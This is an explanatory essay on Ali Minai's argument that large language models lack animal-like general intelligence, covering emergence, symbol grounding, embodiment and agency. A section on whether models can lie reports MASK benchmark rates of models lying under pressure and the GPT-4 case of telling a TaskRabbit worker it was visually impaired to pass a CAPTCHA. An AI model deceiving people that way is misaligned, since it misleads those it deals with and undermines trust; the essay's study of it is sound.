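# Ali Minai on whether large language models are general intelligence

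## Minai's essays and his idea of intelligence

Ali Minai is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Cincinnati who studies neural networks and complex systems. In essays for the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily and in two longer papers, he argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned something deep about language but lack the kind of general intelligence that animals have. Some people believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean an artificial system with broad, human-level ability, has arrived or is close. Minai, who uses animal intelligence as his standard, thinks it is still a good way off.

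Minai's background combines engineering and brain science. According to the International Neural Network Society, of which he was president in 2015–16, he wrote his doctoral dissertation on the robustness of neural networks and then spent two years modeling the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. He now directs a laboratory for complex adaptive systems, which he says include brains and human societies.

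### The writings

- February 2019: in "What AI Fails to Understand – For Now", Minai argues that the AI of the time lacked understanding, a lack that his title presents as temporary.
- March 6, 2023: Minai (2023), in *Deep Intelligence*, a position paper in the journal *Cognitive Computation*, argues that the dominant methods of AI are unlikely to produce general intelligence of the natural kind, and that researchers should borrow the strategies of evolution and bodily development.
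- April 3, 2023 (the date in the article index Upcarta (2023)): "Thinking Through the Risks of AI" opens with the question of how intelligent ChatGPT is. Minai's "simple answer" is that it is not, and he goes on to the dangers of such systems.
- 2023: in "The Ghost in the Machine", published in two parts, he applies the theory of emergence to LLMs and credits them with a deep grasp of language, though not with general intelligence.
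- May 2025: Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that a generally intelligent agent can never be completely obedient to human wishes. The best to hope for is behavior that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as with well-behaved people and trained animals.
- 2025: "Sweetening the Bitter Lesson" is a critique of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods with more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.
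- January 2026: Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI and print a personal statement by Minai under the title "Natural AI". Their joint text contains a hypothesis close to his own, that general intelligence requires a body, though a body may not be enough.

The journal received "Deep Intelligence" in June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the celebrated AI systems "of today" that Minai judges in it are ones that most of the public had never used. The later models did not change his mind on the main point, and in his 2025 paper he still describes LLMs as passive and without drives of their own.

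### How a language model produces text

An LLM is a neural network, which is a very large set of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Its input and output are tokens, meaning words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Minai's example is the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times". Suppose the text so far is "It was the best of times, it was the". The network gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

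*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The operator chooses *T*, the "temperature". In an example with invented scores and only three candidate words, "worst" scores 5, "spring" 2 and "age" 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 94, 5 and 2 percent (they total 101 because of rounding). At a temperature of 2, they flatten to about 74, 16 and 10 percent, so the less likely words turn up more often.

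The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why the same prompt can yield different answers. If the program draws "worst", it adds "worst" to the text and feeds the whole text back into the network, which computes probabilities for the next token. The program produces a long essay by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

To continue the sentence well, the network has to give weight to the right earlier words, which it does through a mechanism called attention. "Best", seven tokens before the gap counting the comma, is more useful for predicting the next word than the "the" just before it. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to measure relevance, converts the results into weights that add up to one,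 and uses these weights to average the values. In the example, a large weight for "best" would bring information about that word to the position where the network predicts the next one, making its opposite more likely. An LLM does this many times in parallel and through many layers, with later layers working on the output of earlier ones.

The weights start out random, as do the predictions, and training adjusts them. Engineers run enormous amounts of text through the network and compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. If that token is "worst", the penalty is 2.3 when the network gave it a probability of 10 percent and about 0.06 at 94 percent. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then shifts all the weights slightly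 in the direction that lowers it. Developers usually follow this with more training, for example on human ratings of the answers.

After training, the weights do not change. Fellous and colleagues point out that an LLM has only two time scales, long and costly training and fast use, whereas living things learn over seconds, hours and years. No programmer writes rules of grammar or facts about Dickens into the network. Any grammar or knowledge of Dickens it has comes from the repeated adjustment of its weights, which is why Minai uses the idea of emergence to make sense of LLMs.

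### Intelligence as a capacity of animals

In "Deep Intelligence", Minai ascribes intelligence to all animals with central nervous systems. He starts much further back in evolution than much work in AI, which begins with abilities that people associate with the human brain, such as reasoning, planning and language. He describes intelligence as "an inherent understanding of the world" that lets an animal exploit its surroundings to survive. His examples are a spider weaving a web, an octopus changing color to hide, a leopard stalking deer and a human shopping for groceries. These behaviors differ greatly in complexity, depending on the animal's body and nervous system, but Minai counts them all as what he calls natural intelligence.

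He also holds that natural intelligence is always general, "even at the simplest level". By "general" he means the way an animal does things more than the number of things it does, so the term applies even to a spider, which does few. An animal has a single model of how its world works, and this model connects all its senses and possible actions. In his later account, perception turns sensory signals into a view that the animal can act on, drives such as hunger and curiosity give it reasons to act, and cognition links what it perceives to what it does. Memory is part of all of these and connects them. For the leopard, smelling the deer, remembering where deer drink, feeling hungry and crouching are aspects of one process, so no separate step is needed to make them agree.

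Minai thinks common sense follows from this. Something new connects to everything the animal already knows, so the animal can often respond sensibly without having been trained for the situation. A system that has learned from a dataset has only that data to draw on, so much of what happens in reality will be unfamiliar to it.

He backs this up by arguing against building general intelligence piece by piece, whether by adding one skill after another to a language model or by joining many specialist systems into one. He says there is no complete list of the tasks that make up intelligence: "After merging N tasks, there will always be an (N + 1)th." The specialist systems would also learn and represent things differently, and would conflict once joined.

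The part of this argument about the endless list of tasks is weaker than it was. It fits a field in which most systems did one job each, which is how Minai described deep learning in 2022. LLMs acquired many skills from a single kind of training, without a separate module for each. Fellous and colleagues grant that LLMs reach human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks, but note that small changes to a problem, which people handle easily, can still cause them to make mistakes. The point about integration does not depend on the list of tasks, since a network can answer questions on every subject and still have no perception, motive and action that belong to one creature.

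By 2025 Minai had a more formal definition. An agent is generally intelligent if it can, without outside direction, make use of its surroundings "productively, actively, creatively, and opportunistically" in nearly every situation that its native environment presents, including very novel ones. The agent exploits its environment on its own behalf, so its usefulness to others is not part of the definition. The standard is also relative to the agent's native environment, so a fish's helplessness on land does not count against it.

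The new definition is also more open to machines. The 2023 paper restricts natural intelligence to animals, which excludes computers by definition. The later version covers any autonomous agent, physical or virtual. Minai prefers "specific form" to "embodiment", the usual word for having a body through which to sense and act, because he thinks people now take "embodiment" to mean only the outward body. He also includes internal organization, down to the molecules in an animal and across a similar range of scales in a virtual agent.

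### The seven features

"Deep Intelligence" lists seven features that stand out in natural intelligence. The first is autonomy, which means that behavior arises from the animal's interaction with its surroundings, guided by its own drives and emotions. A leopard hunts because it is hungry, without anyone giving it the task. Another feature is integrity, which means that intelligence belongs to the whole animal, and the animal meets the world as a single entity. A leopard that hears a twig snap while watching a deer perceives the sound and the sight as parts of one situation.

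Minai uses "fluency" to mean that animals sense and act continuously in real time and can learn from very little experience. A child, for example, learns not to touch a hot stove after doing it once. Animals do some rehearsal offline, but nothing like the months of processing stored data needed to train an AI model.

For Minai, adaptivity includes more than learning. A newborn foal can stand and walk within hours because evolution has already wired its spinal cord. Its body then changes in stages as it grows, practice refines its gait, and it adjusts each stride to the ground. Minai counts all four processes as adaptation, and he thinks the slow ones make the fast ones possible, since an animal that starts with a suitable structure has far less to learn.

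Versatility is the use of one brain and body for everything. An octopus, for example, crawls, hunts and explores with the same arms. Resilience is the ability to survive unforeseeable situations, as when a dog that has lost a leg learns to run on three. Finally, evolvability is the capacity of a design to become more complex over generations without breaking down. Minai explains it largely by modularity: evolution copies, varies and recombines parts that already work. One of his examples is the human cortex, which has many repeated columns of cells.

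Minai reserves the term "intelligent system" for systems that have all seven features to some degree, and calls it absurd to apply the term to a single function such as vision or language. In his view, the celebrated AI systems of the day had almost none of these features. The exception was adaptivity, which they had only in a "superficial, narrowly defined way", because engineers fixed the design at the outset and left all further adaptation to network training.

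The list is persuasive as a description of animals but has some gaps as a test for machines. Minai does not set a threshold for how much of a feature is enough, and he says himself that no applicable metrics exist for the tasks of intelligence. Evolvability also differs from the other features because it belongs to a lineage. A particular leopard would be no less clever if its descendants could never improve. More seriously, all seven features occur together in the only generally intelligent creatures known in 2022, but this does not show that intelligence needs every one of them. Minai would have to reply that they occur together for a reason, and he looks for that reason in the way intelligence comes about.

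### Emergence

Minai sets three conditions for emergence. The system as a whole must have a large-scale property that none of its parts has. That property must depend on a particular pattern of interaction among the parts, so that the same parts in a heap would not produce it. And the pattern must arise through self-organization, without a designer.

A flock of starlings meets all three conditions. No single bird has the shape of the flock, the shape depends on how each bird responds to its neighbors, and no bird directs the rest. A mechanical watch meets only the first two, because its gears cannot tell the time individually or unassembled, but a watchmaker arranged them. The third condition is therefore the strictest. Engineers build an LLM's network and then leave it to adjust its own weights, and whether it meets the third condition depends on what it learns from text.

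Minai also distinguishes two kinds of emergence, contingent and essential. The meaning of the word "apple" is contingent. The individual letters do not have this meaning, and the string has it only because English speakers use it for a fruit. Another string would work as well, and this one means nothing to someone who knows no English. Life is his example of essential emergence. No molecule in a cell is alive, but the cell is alive because of how its molecules interact, which does not depend on a convention or an observer.

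In Minai's account, natural intelligence, like life, does not depend on anyone's interpretation. It emerges from an organism's structure and dynamics as the organism deals with its environment. A leopard's stalking, for example, works whether or not anyone interprets it. An LLM's sentences are harder to classify because words get their meaning from the people who use them.

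## What language models learn from text, and what Minai says they miss

In "The Ghost in the Machine", Minai argues that both grammar and meaning emerge in LLMs, although training rewards only the prediction of the next token. Grammar helps with that prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", most writers put "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A network that tracks the subject will predict "are" more reliably than one that relies on the last noun, so training favors weights that track the subject. Facts about the world help in the same way. Some information about glass and stone makes it easier to predict the end of "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it".

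Minai compares training to evolution to answer the objection that it is optimization rather than self-organization. The objection rests on the fact that engineers choose a quantity and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. Natural selection likewise favors whatever increases reproductive success, but no one designed the eye. Eyes improved because animals with better ones left more offspring. Similarly, training favors better prediction, and models learn grammar because it improves prediction.

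The comparison answers the objection, because the engineers specify the target but not the grammar. It is less apt in another respect, because people wrote the training text, which is already full of grammar, while evolution had no existing eyes to copy. An LLM largely reconstructs an order that human speakers had already created.

### Autocomplete and parrots

Minai rejects two popular descriptions of LLMs. "Autocomplete on steroids" likens them to the word suggestions on a phone. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

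"Autocomplete" accurately describes the procedure, since the program adds one token at a time, but it leaves out what a network has to learn to do this well. A simple phone keyboard can suggest "you" after "thank" by counting pairs of words. Counting fails for longer passages because almost all of them are new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, far more than any collection of text could contain. A system that continues new passages sensibly must have learned something more general than which sequences occurred before.

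One of Minai's examples is an exchange with a chatbot about ink and orange juice. Few people write about the two together, so a sensible answer is unlikely to come from a stored sentence. But one conversation can't show how the model would do with other odd pairs.

His evidence from inside a network is stronger. Christopher Manning and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model that learned mainly by filling in words hidden from sentences. Linguists represent the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the tree connects "was out of food" to "chef" and not to the nearer "store". BERT represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers looked for a single matrix *B* that would make the quantity

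‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

approximately equal to the number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree. They found one that let them reconstruct much of the tree for sentences they had not used to find it. The same method worked much less well on a network with untrained weights, so the matrix was not doing all the work. Nobody had given BERT any trees. Its training did differ from that of a chatbot's model, since it used the words on both sides of a gap and also had to judge whether one sentence followed another, but neither task came with any labels for grammar.

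Other researchers have used similar methods to look for a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things in the world are related and what causes what. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites work that recovered positions in board games, and locations in space and time, from the internal activity of language models. In the best-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then tell from its internal numbers which pieces were on which squares. When they changed those numbers to match a different position, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in that position, which showed that it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

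Othello is a favorable case because a list of moves determines the whole position, whereas a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what a person standing in it would notice. Still, the Othello result is evidence against the idea that prediction can produce only surface patterns.

Minai also revised his criticism of how language models handle causation after seeing results on causal inference. Such results should be interpreted carefully because people often write down what causes what. A model can correctly say that smoking causes cancer without being able to work out an unfamiliar cause from observations. Even so, Minai stated in 2025 that it is wrong to say that LLMs have no world model or cannot think. He disagrees with their admirers about what that world model is based on.

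### The grounding argument

Grounding is the connection of a word or an inner representation to what it stands for. Minai's argument about it has three premises and a conclusion:

- LLMs get the meanings of words from the statistics of how people use words together.
- People's meanings for concrete words rest on sensation and action.
- People's meanings for abstract words rest on their meanings for concrete ones.
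- LLMs therefore lack the foundation of human meaning, and the meanings they have are "ghost-like".

The premise about statistics draws on the distributional hypothesis, a 1950s idea from linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink", so a program that records which words appear near each other will place them close together. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, does this by giving each word a list of numbers. When it is trained on ordinary text, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

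Minai's cautionary example is a word2vec model trained on hotel reviews, which linked "king" with mattress sizes. The link was accurate for hotel reviews, where "king" usually refers to a bed. But the model had no other information about kings, so it could not have detected that anything was missing.

The example is weaker evidence against LLMs, which learn from a much wider range of text. Word2vec also gives a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, while attention lets an LLM represent the "king" of a hotel room differently from the king of Denmark. This sensitivity to context extends to the bodily side of meaning. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate how strongly ambiguous words in context involve the senses and parts of the body. As with human ratings, a word's ratings differed more between contexts where it had different meanings. The match with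 human ratings was imperfect, and another effect found with human ratings was smaller with GPT-4's and appeared on only one of the measures.

Minai's examples for the premise about concrete words include "burn", "near" and "far". Someone who has touched a hot pan connects "burn" with pain and with pulling a hand away. "Near" and "far" depend on what a person can reach, or how long it takes to walk somewhere. A dictionary can define these words only by using other words.

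The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has made this point since 1990, when he named it the symbol grounding problem. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) grants that people learn many meanings from descriptions alone, but he calls this verbal grounding parasitic on direct contact with things. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". Without any direct contact, a learner would find each word defined only by other words they didn't understand.

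It is less certain that the contact has to be part of the meaning. Many psychologists think that people understand a word by partly re-creating the relevant sensations and movements, a process called embodied simulation. Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that if comprehension requires such simulation, one can conclude without any testing that text-only LLMs don't understand language. But according to *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), informed people can disagree about the role of grounding in human meaning, so it makes sense to look for measurable differences.

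### How well text captures the senses and the body

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made the most direct comparison. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words by two groups of people, one of 829 and one of 3,500. The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not concern a specific sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. For example, raters were asked how much they experience "flower" by smelling and how much through actions of the torso.

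The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers then tested whether each model's ratings resembled a person's as closely as another person's did. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
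|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Minai's argument predicts this pattern. The models did best on the questions that had least to do with the body, and neither text-only model reached the human level on any sensory or motor dimension. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for how concrete the words were.

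The weak motor results don't necessarily show a limit on what language can convey. One possible explanation that Xu and colleagues give is that people seldom describe movements in writing. Hardly anyone mentions what their torso does when they pick a flower, for example. If that is the cause, the gap is in the data, and more or better text could partly fill it. The models also date from 2022 and 2023, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

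Text contains a good deal of sensory information. The experiments in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024) extracted clear measurements of perceptual similarity from language models. GPT-4 divided the same color codes into different categories in Russian and in English, as one might expect if it relied on how speakers of each language talk about color.

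Rating tasks are also limited because even perfect answers would show only that a model knew how people experience flowers, which is not the same as having smelled one. Low scores are therefore evidence for Minai, but high scores would not refute him unless he said what else a grounded system could do.

### Color without sight

Studying people born blind can test how much language teaches without one of the senses. John Locke thought they could never really understand color. In Johns Hopkins University research described by the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind, like sighted people, understood that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. Many people born blind also share color associations such as red with hot and blue with cold, which Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) examined in *Learning about color from language*. Many blind people also know that red is closer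 to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper* (2023), a joint review of research on abstract concepts.

These concepts are more than empty labels. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) discusses a finding that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to an abstract word such as "freedom" or to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

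Language does not supply everything, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them into groups.

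This evidence rules out a strong version of the grounding argument, in which understanding each concrete word requires the sense normally associated with it. It weakens Minai's version less. A blind person who learns that red is hot has felt heat and has a body that moves among objects, while an LLM trained only on text has no senses to start from. Harnad's zebra example fits the blind person's case well, since touch and hearing provide direct experience that descriptions can build on.

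### Abstract words and what comes to mind

Minai's premise about abstract words is related to his 2019 essay "What AI Fails to Understand – For Now", where he treats understanding as recognition that generates new ideas. For example, a driver who understands that a bridge is icy not only labels it "icy" but also thinks of braking early, the truck behind and a possible alternative route.

By that standard, LLMs have improved a great deal since 2019, because they readily produce relevant ideas that were not in the prompt. Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether the ideas that models produce for abstract words resemble people's. They gave 21 models the instructions from an earlier experiment in which people listed properties, situations or associations for words such as "justice". For "art", a person might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert. The researchers sorted the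 answers into four categories: sensation and movement, internal states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations.

They then calculated, for each category, whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from a model. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of figures rose and fell together perfectly across the 293 words, and 0 would mean no such relation. The best model averaged about 0.38, while the researchers estimated two groups of people would reach 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. A second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, gave nearly the same result. Larger models did not do reliably better on the main test.

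The models did better when the researchers asked them to rate words directly on dimensions such as emotion, touch and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models achieved 78 percent of the human level in rating but only 32 percent in listing. The models had information that they did not use unless prompted, as did the blind participants who sorted fruit.

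This is good evidence that people and current LLMs connect abstract words to experience differently, but weaker evidence that the lack of a body is the cause. Models that had not yet been trained to be assistants were moderately closer to people, so developers' choices account for some of the gap. A different first association also doesn't always mean worse understanding. A lawyer and a former prisoner may list very different things for "justice" and both understand the word.

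Minai holds that abstract words depend on concrete ones, which in turn depend on the body. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan and colleagues, 2026) raises the competing possibility that language is a key ingredient in creating human-like intelligence. Earlier researchers had treated language as a problem for an already intelligent system to solve. If language is such an ingredient, a machine that learns from it gains some of the structure of human thought as well as its vocabulary. This would help explain why LLMs reason as well as they do without bodies, though learning from language would still not give them the experience Minai thinks they lack.

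### One reality or many

A more ambitious reply to the grounding argument is that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whichever kind of data they learn from. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things, with text and photographs as different shadows of one world.

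To test this, the researchers gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models. For each item, they measured how much the two kinds of model agreed on which other items were most similar to it. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement was still low, at about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

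Minai replies that there is no single picture of reality for all agents to converge on, because each agent's reality depends on its affordances. An affordance is something an agent can perceive or do in an environment, given the agent's form. A tree is a place to rest for a leopard, food for a giraffe and an obstacle for a buffalo. If an agent's world model is organized around what it can do, these animals will have different models of the same savanna, and all of those models can be good.

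Both sides are partly right. The leopard and the buffalo must agree on where the tree is to avoid walking into it, so some convergence is likely among agents that share a world. But they need not agree on which things are alike, which is what Huh and colleagues measured. The results of Chlapanis and colleagues also suggest that models can converge without getting closer to how people see the world. In the listing task, models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The researchers note that overlapping training data may be part of the reason, in which case the agreement reflects shared internet text more than it reflects reality.

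If a lack of sensory data is the main problem, training on images and video ought to help, and in some respects it does. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to vision. How closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement. In an earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues reported that the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to imagine. For actions with the feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can usually see the things they touch.

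OpenAI changed more than the data between the two models, so images may not account for all of the improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the same analysis explained only about 26 percent of the variation. Gemini was trained on video as well as images, but it did not reach the human level on any of the 11 sensory and motor dimensions. Training on images also did not close the gap in the listing task. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, propose testing whether sound or smell would add something that language and vision do not.

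Training a model on other kinds of data, such as video, would weaken Minai's claim that its meanings come only from words, but would not fully answer his point about affordances. A video of someone opening a jar shows the lid turning and perhaps the strain on the person's face. But a viewer who only watches misses what they would learn from trying to open a jar themselves and finding that the lid won't move.

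## Agency, bodies and learning from experience

Minai uses "agency" to mean the self-generated desire to achieve specific goals. Such a desire can lead to learning, as when a person who wants to open a jar learns something about jars by struggling with the lid. Minai thinks LLMs have no agency. They have no drives, keep no lasting memory of their conversations, and do nothing until someone sends them a query.

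This is accurate for the network but less so for many products built on it. Developers now run LLMs inside programs called agents. The program gives the model a goal and a list of commands, such as opening a web page or running code. When the model outputs a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. One query can start hours of activity, and the program can save notes for later sessions.

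Minai makes an exception for an LLM that acts on the internet as the core of a larger system, which he says would be a "real but alien intelligence". This fits his definition, by which he judges an agent in its native environment. Web pages and files offer such an agent things to perceive and do, as trees do for a leopard, but these affordances have little in common with an animal's. Today's agents most clearly lack drives, since even a coding agent that works all night does so because a person wanted a program.

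### Can a language model lie?

Minai also says that LLMs cannot lie deliberately, which would follow if they have no purposes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 models for something close to deliberate lying. They defined a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is intended to make the listener accept it as true.

The researchers asked a model a factual question three times in neutral terms to establish what it "believed", and checked yes-or-no answers with two related questions. They also gave the model a reason to state something false, for example by having it write for an organization with a stake in the answer. They counted its statement under pressure as a lie only if its neutral answers were consistent and the statement contradicted them.

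Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier statements, its answers matched their classification in 83.6 percent of the clear cases.

These falsehoods were therefore not simple mistakes. It is harder to say whether they were deliberate, because the researchers wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had that intent. Minai could reply that the person who wrote the prompt was lying, not the model.

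That reply works less well for a case from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4, which Ren and colleagues also mention. Testers gave the model a task that required getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve it. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it was visually impaired. The testers supplied the goal, but the model chose the lie as a means to it. Minai's claim is too strong unless "deliberately" means "in pursuit of the model's own goal".

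### Four additions

Minai names four additions that would make AI more dangerous:

- Embodiment: a physical or virtual body.
- Autonomy of purpose: the ability to choose its own goals.
- Self-motivation: acting from its own drives, without waiting for a request.
- Self-enhancement: the ability to improve itself.

Minai thinks true intelligence could emerge only from combining all four in a sufficiently complex system. But he thinks AI can be dangerous without being intelligent, since a virus has no intelligence and can still do enormous harm.

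Engineers have made more progress on some of these than on others. A self-driving car has a body, and a coding agent can work on AI software, but people choose the goals of both. Even a robot that cleaned whenever it detected dirt would be pursuing its maker's goal.

### Skill before thought

Minai's reason for including a body comes from evolution. He argues that slow, deliberate thinking grows out of fast, automatic thinking, or, in the terms Daniel Kahneman popularized, that System 2 grows out of System 1. The earliest animals with behavior had sensors connected almost directly to muscles, so a stimulus set off a fixed response. Evolution then added senses, made bodies more flexible and enlarged the nervous system between sensors and muscles. In the human line this middle part grew fastest, and Minai holds that its added layers made language, abstraction and explicit reasoning possible.

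This order helps to explain Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how hard they are. Minai's example is laundry. A shirt lands in a different shape each time, and whoever folds it has to find the collar and adjust their grip as the cloth slips. A chatbot can explain how to fold a shirt, which is easier than folding one.

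Minai correctly predicted that AI programmers would arrive before household robots. Programmers now use coding agents every day. Household robots are at an earlier stage, although they have improved. Physical Intelligence (2025), a robotics company, reported in *π0.5* that its robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though not reliably. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

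However, the successful forecast counts against the claim about System 2. If deliberate thought had to grow out of bodily skill, a machine that cannot fold a shirt should not be able to program well. Minai's best reply is that LLMs learned to reason from text by people who already had such skills. That is plausible, but it means bodily skill may be necessary to invent reasoning and yet unnecessary to learn it.

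He expected that self-driving cars would not spread soon, and the record so far is mixed. By November 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. The company says its cars crash far less than human drivers do (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

But that month California barred the cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". They had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

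Minai was therefore wrong about city taxis, though there are still no driverless cars that can go anywhere. The freeway incidents are the kind of failure he would expect, since a closure or a police officer can change how a car may drive on a familiar road. Yet if Waymo is right about its crash record, a car can be safer overall than human drivers without matching their common sense in unusual situations.

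### Four ways that animals adapt

The newborn foal that soon walks draws on all four of the processes that Minai counts as adaptation: evolution, development, learning and real-time adjustment.

Evolution supplies useful starting structures. In mammals, for example, genes specify patterns of connections in the visual cortex that help young animals learn to detect visual features. Engineers call this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some things more easily than others.

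Development then adds abilities in stages, which can make learning easier. Suppose, for example, that an arm has ten joints, each with five possible positions. A learner that tried every posture would have to test 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. If it learned the joints two at a time and kept each solution, it would test only five sets of 25 combinations, or 125 in all. Real joints are not so independent, but developing in stages can still make a hard problem manageable.

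Through the third process, learning in the nervous system, the animal adjusts how it controls its body to suit its particular surroundings. Finally, behavior adapts in real time. Groups of muscles tend to act together in patterns called synergies, so the brain can activate a whole pattern without directing each muscle separately.

Minai argues that artificial networks need so much data because they start almost blank, with a fairly uniform structure and no evolution or development behind them. He cites Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work, in which some networks learned a simplified language only when they began with a limited memory that grew. The evidence for starting small is mixed. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) found that similar networks did as well or better with the full language from the start, and LLMs learn grammar although their networks don't grow.

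### A thousand lifetimes of reading

Minai compares the text used to train an LLM with a "thousand lifetimes" of reading. Marc Brysbaert (2019), who reviewed 190 studies of reading speed, put the average for English nonfiction at 238 words a minute. Someone who read for two hours a day for 70 years would read

238 × 120 × 365 × 70 ≈ 730 million words.

Tom Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. That is 225 billion words, or about 310 of these lifetimes, at the usual rough estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words by the same estimate. The estimate is cruder for Qwen3 because its data covered 119 languages and dialects.

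| Daily reading | Words in 70 years | GPT-3, in lifetimes | Qwen3, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 180 million | 1,200 | 150,000 |
| 2 hours | 730 million | 310 | 37,000 |
| 8 hours | 2.9 billion | 77 | 9,200 |

Minai's figure is about right for GPT-3 and an ordinary reader, but far too low for newer models. The comparison also leaves out everything a person sees, hears and touches. Counting that experience would support his point that people learn from more than words, but it would weaken the contrast between how much data humans and machines need to learn.

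Another objection is that training is closer to evolution than to childhood. Once trained, GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which suggests that it did not start those tasks from scratch. But the analogy is limited, because the human genome's three billion or so letters would fit in roughly 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is more like a set of building instructions than a store of knowledge, so a child still has to learn most facts about the world within one lifetime.

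### The bitter lesson

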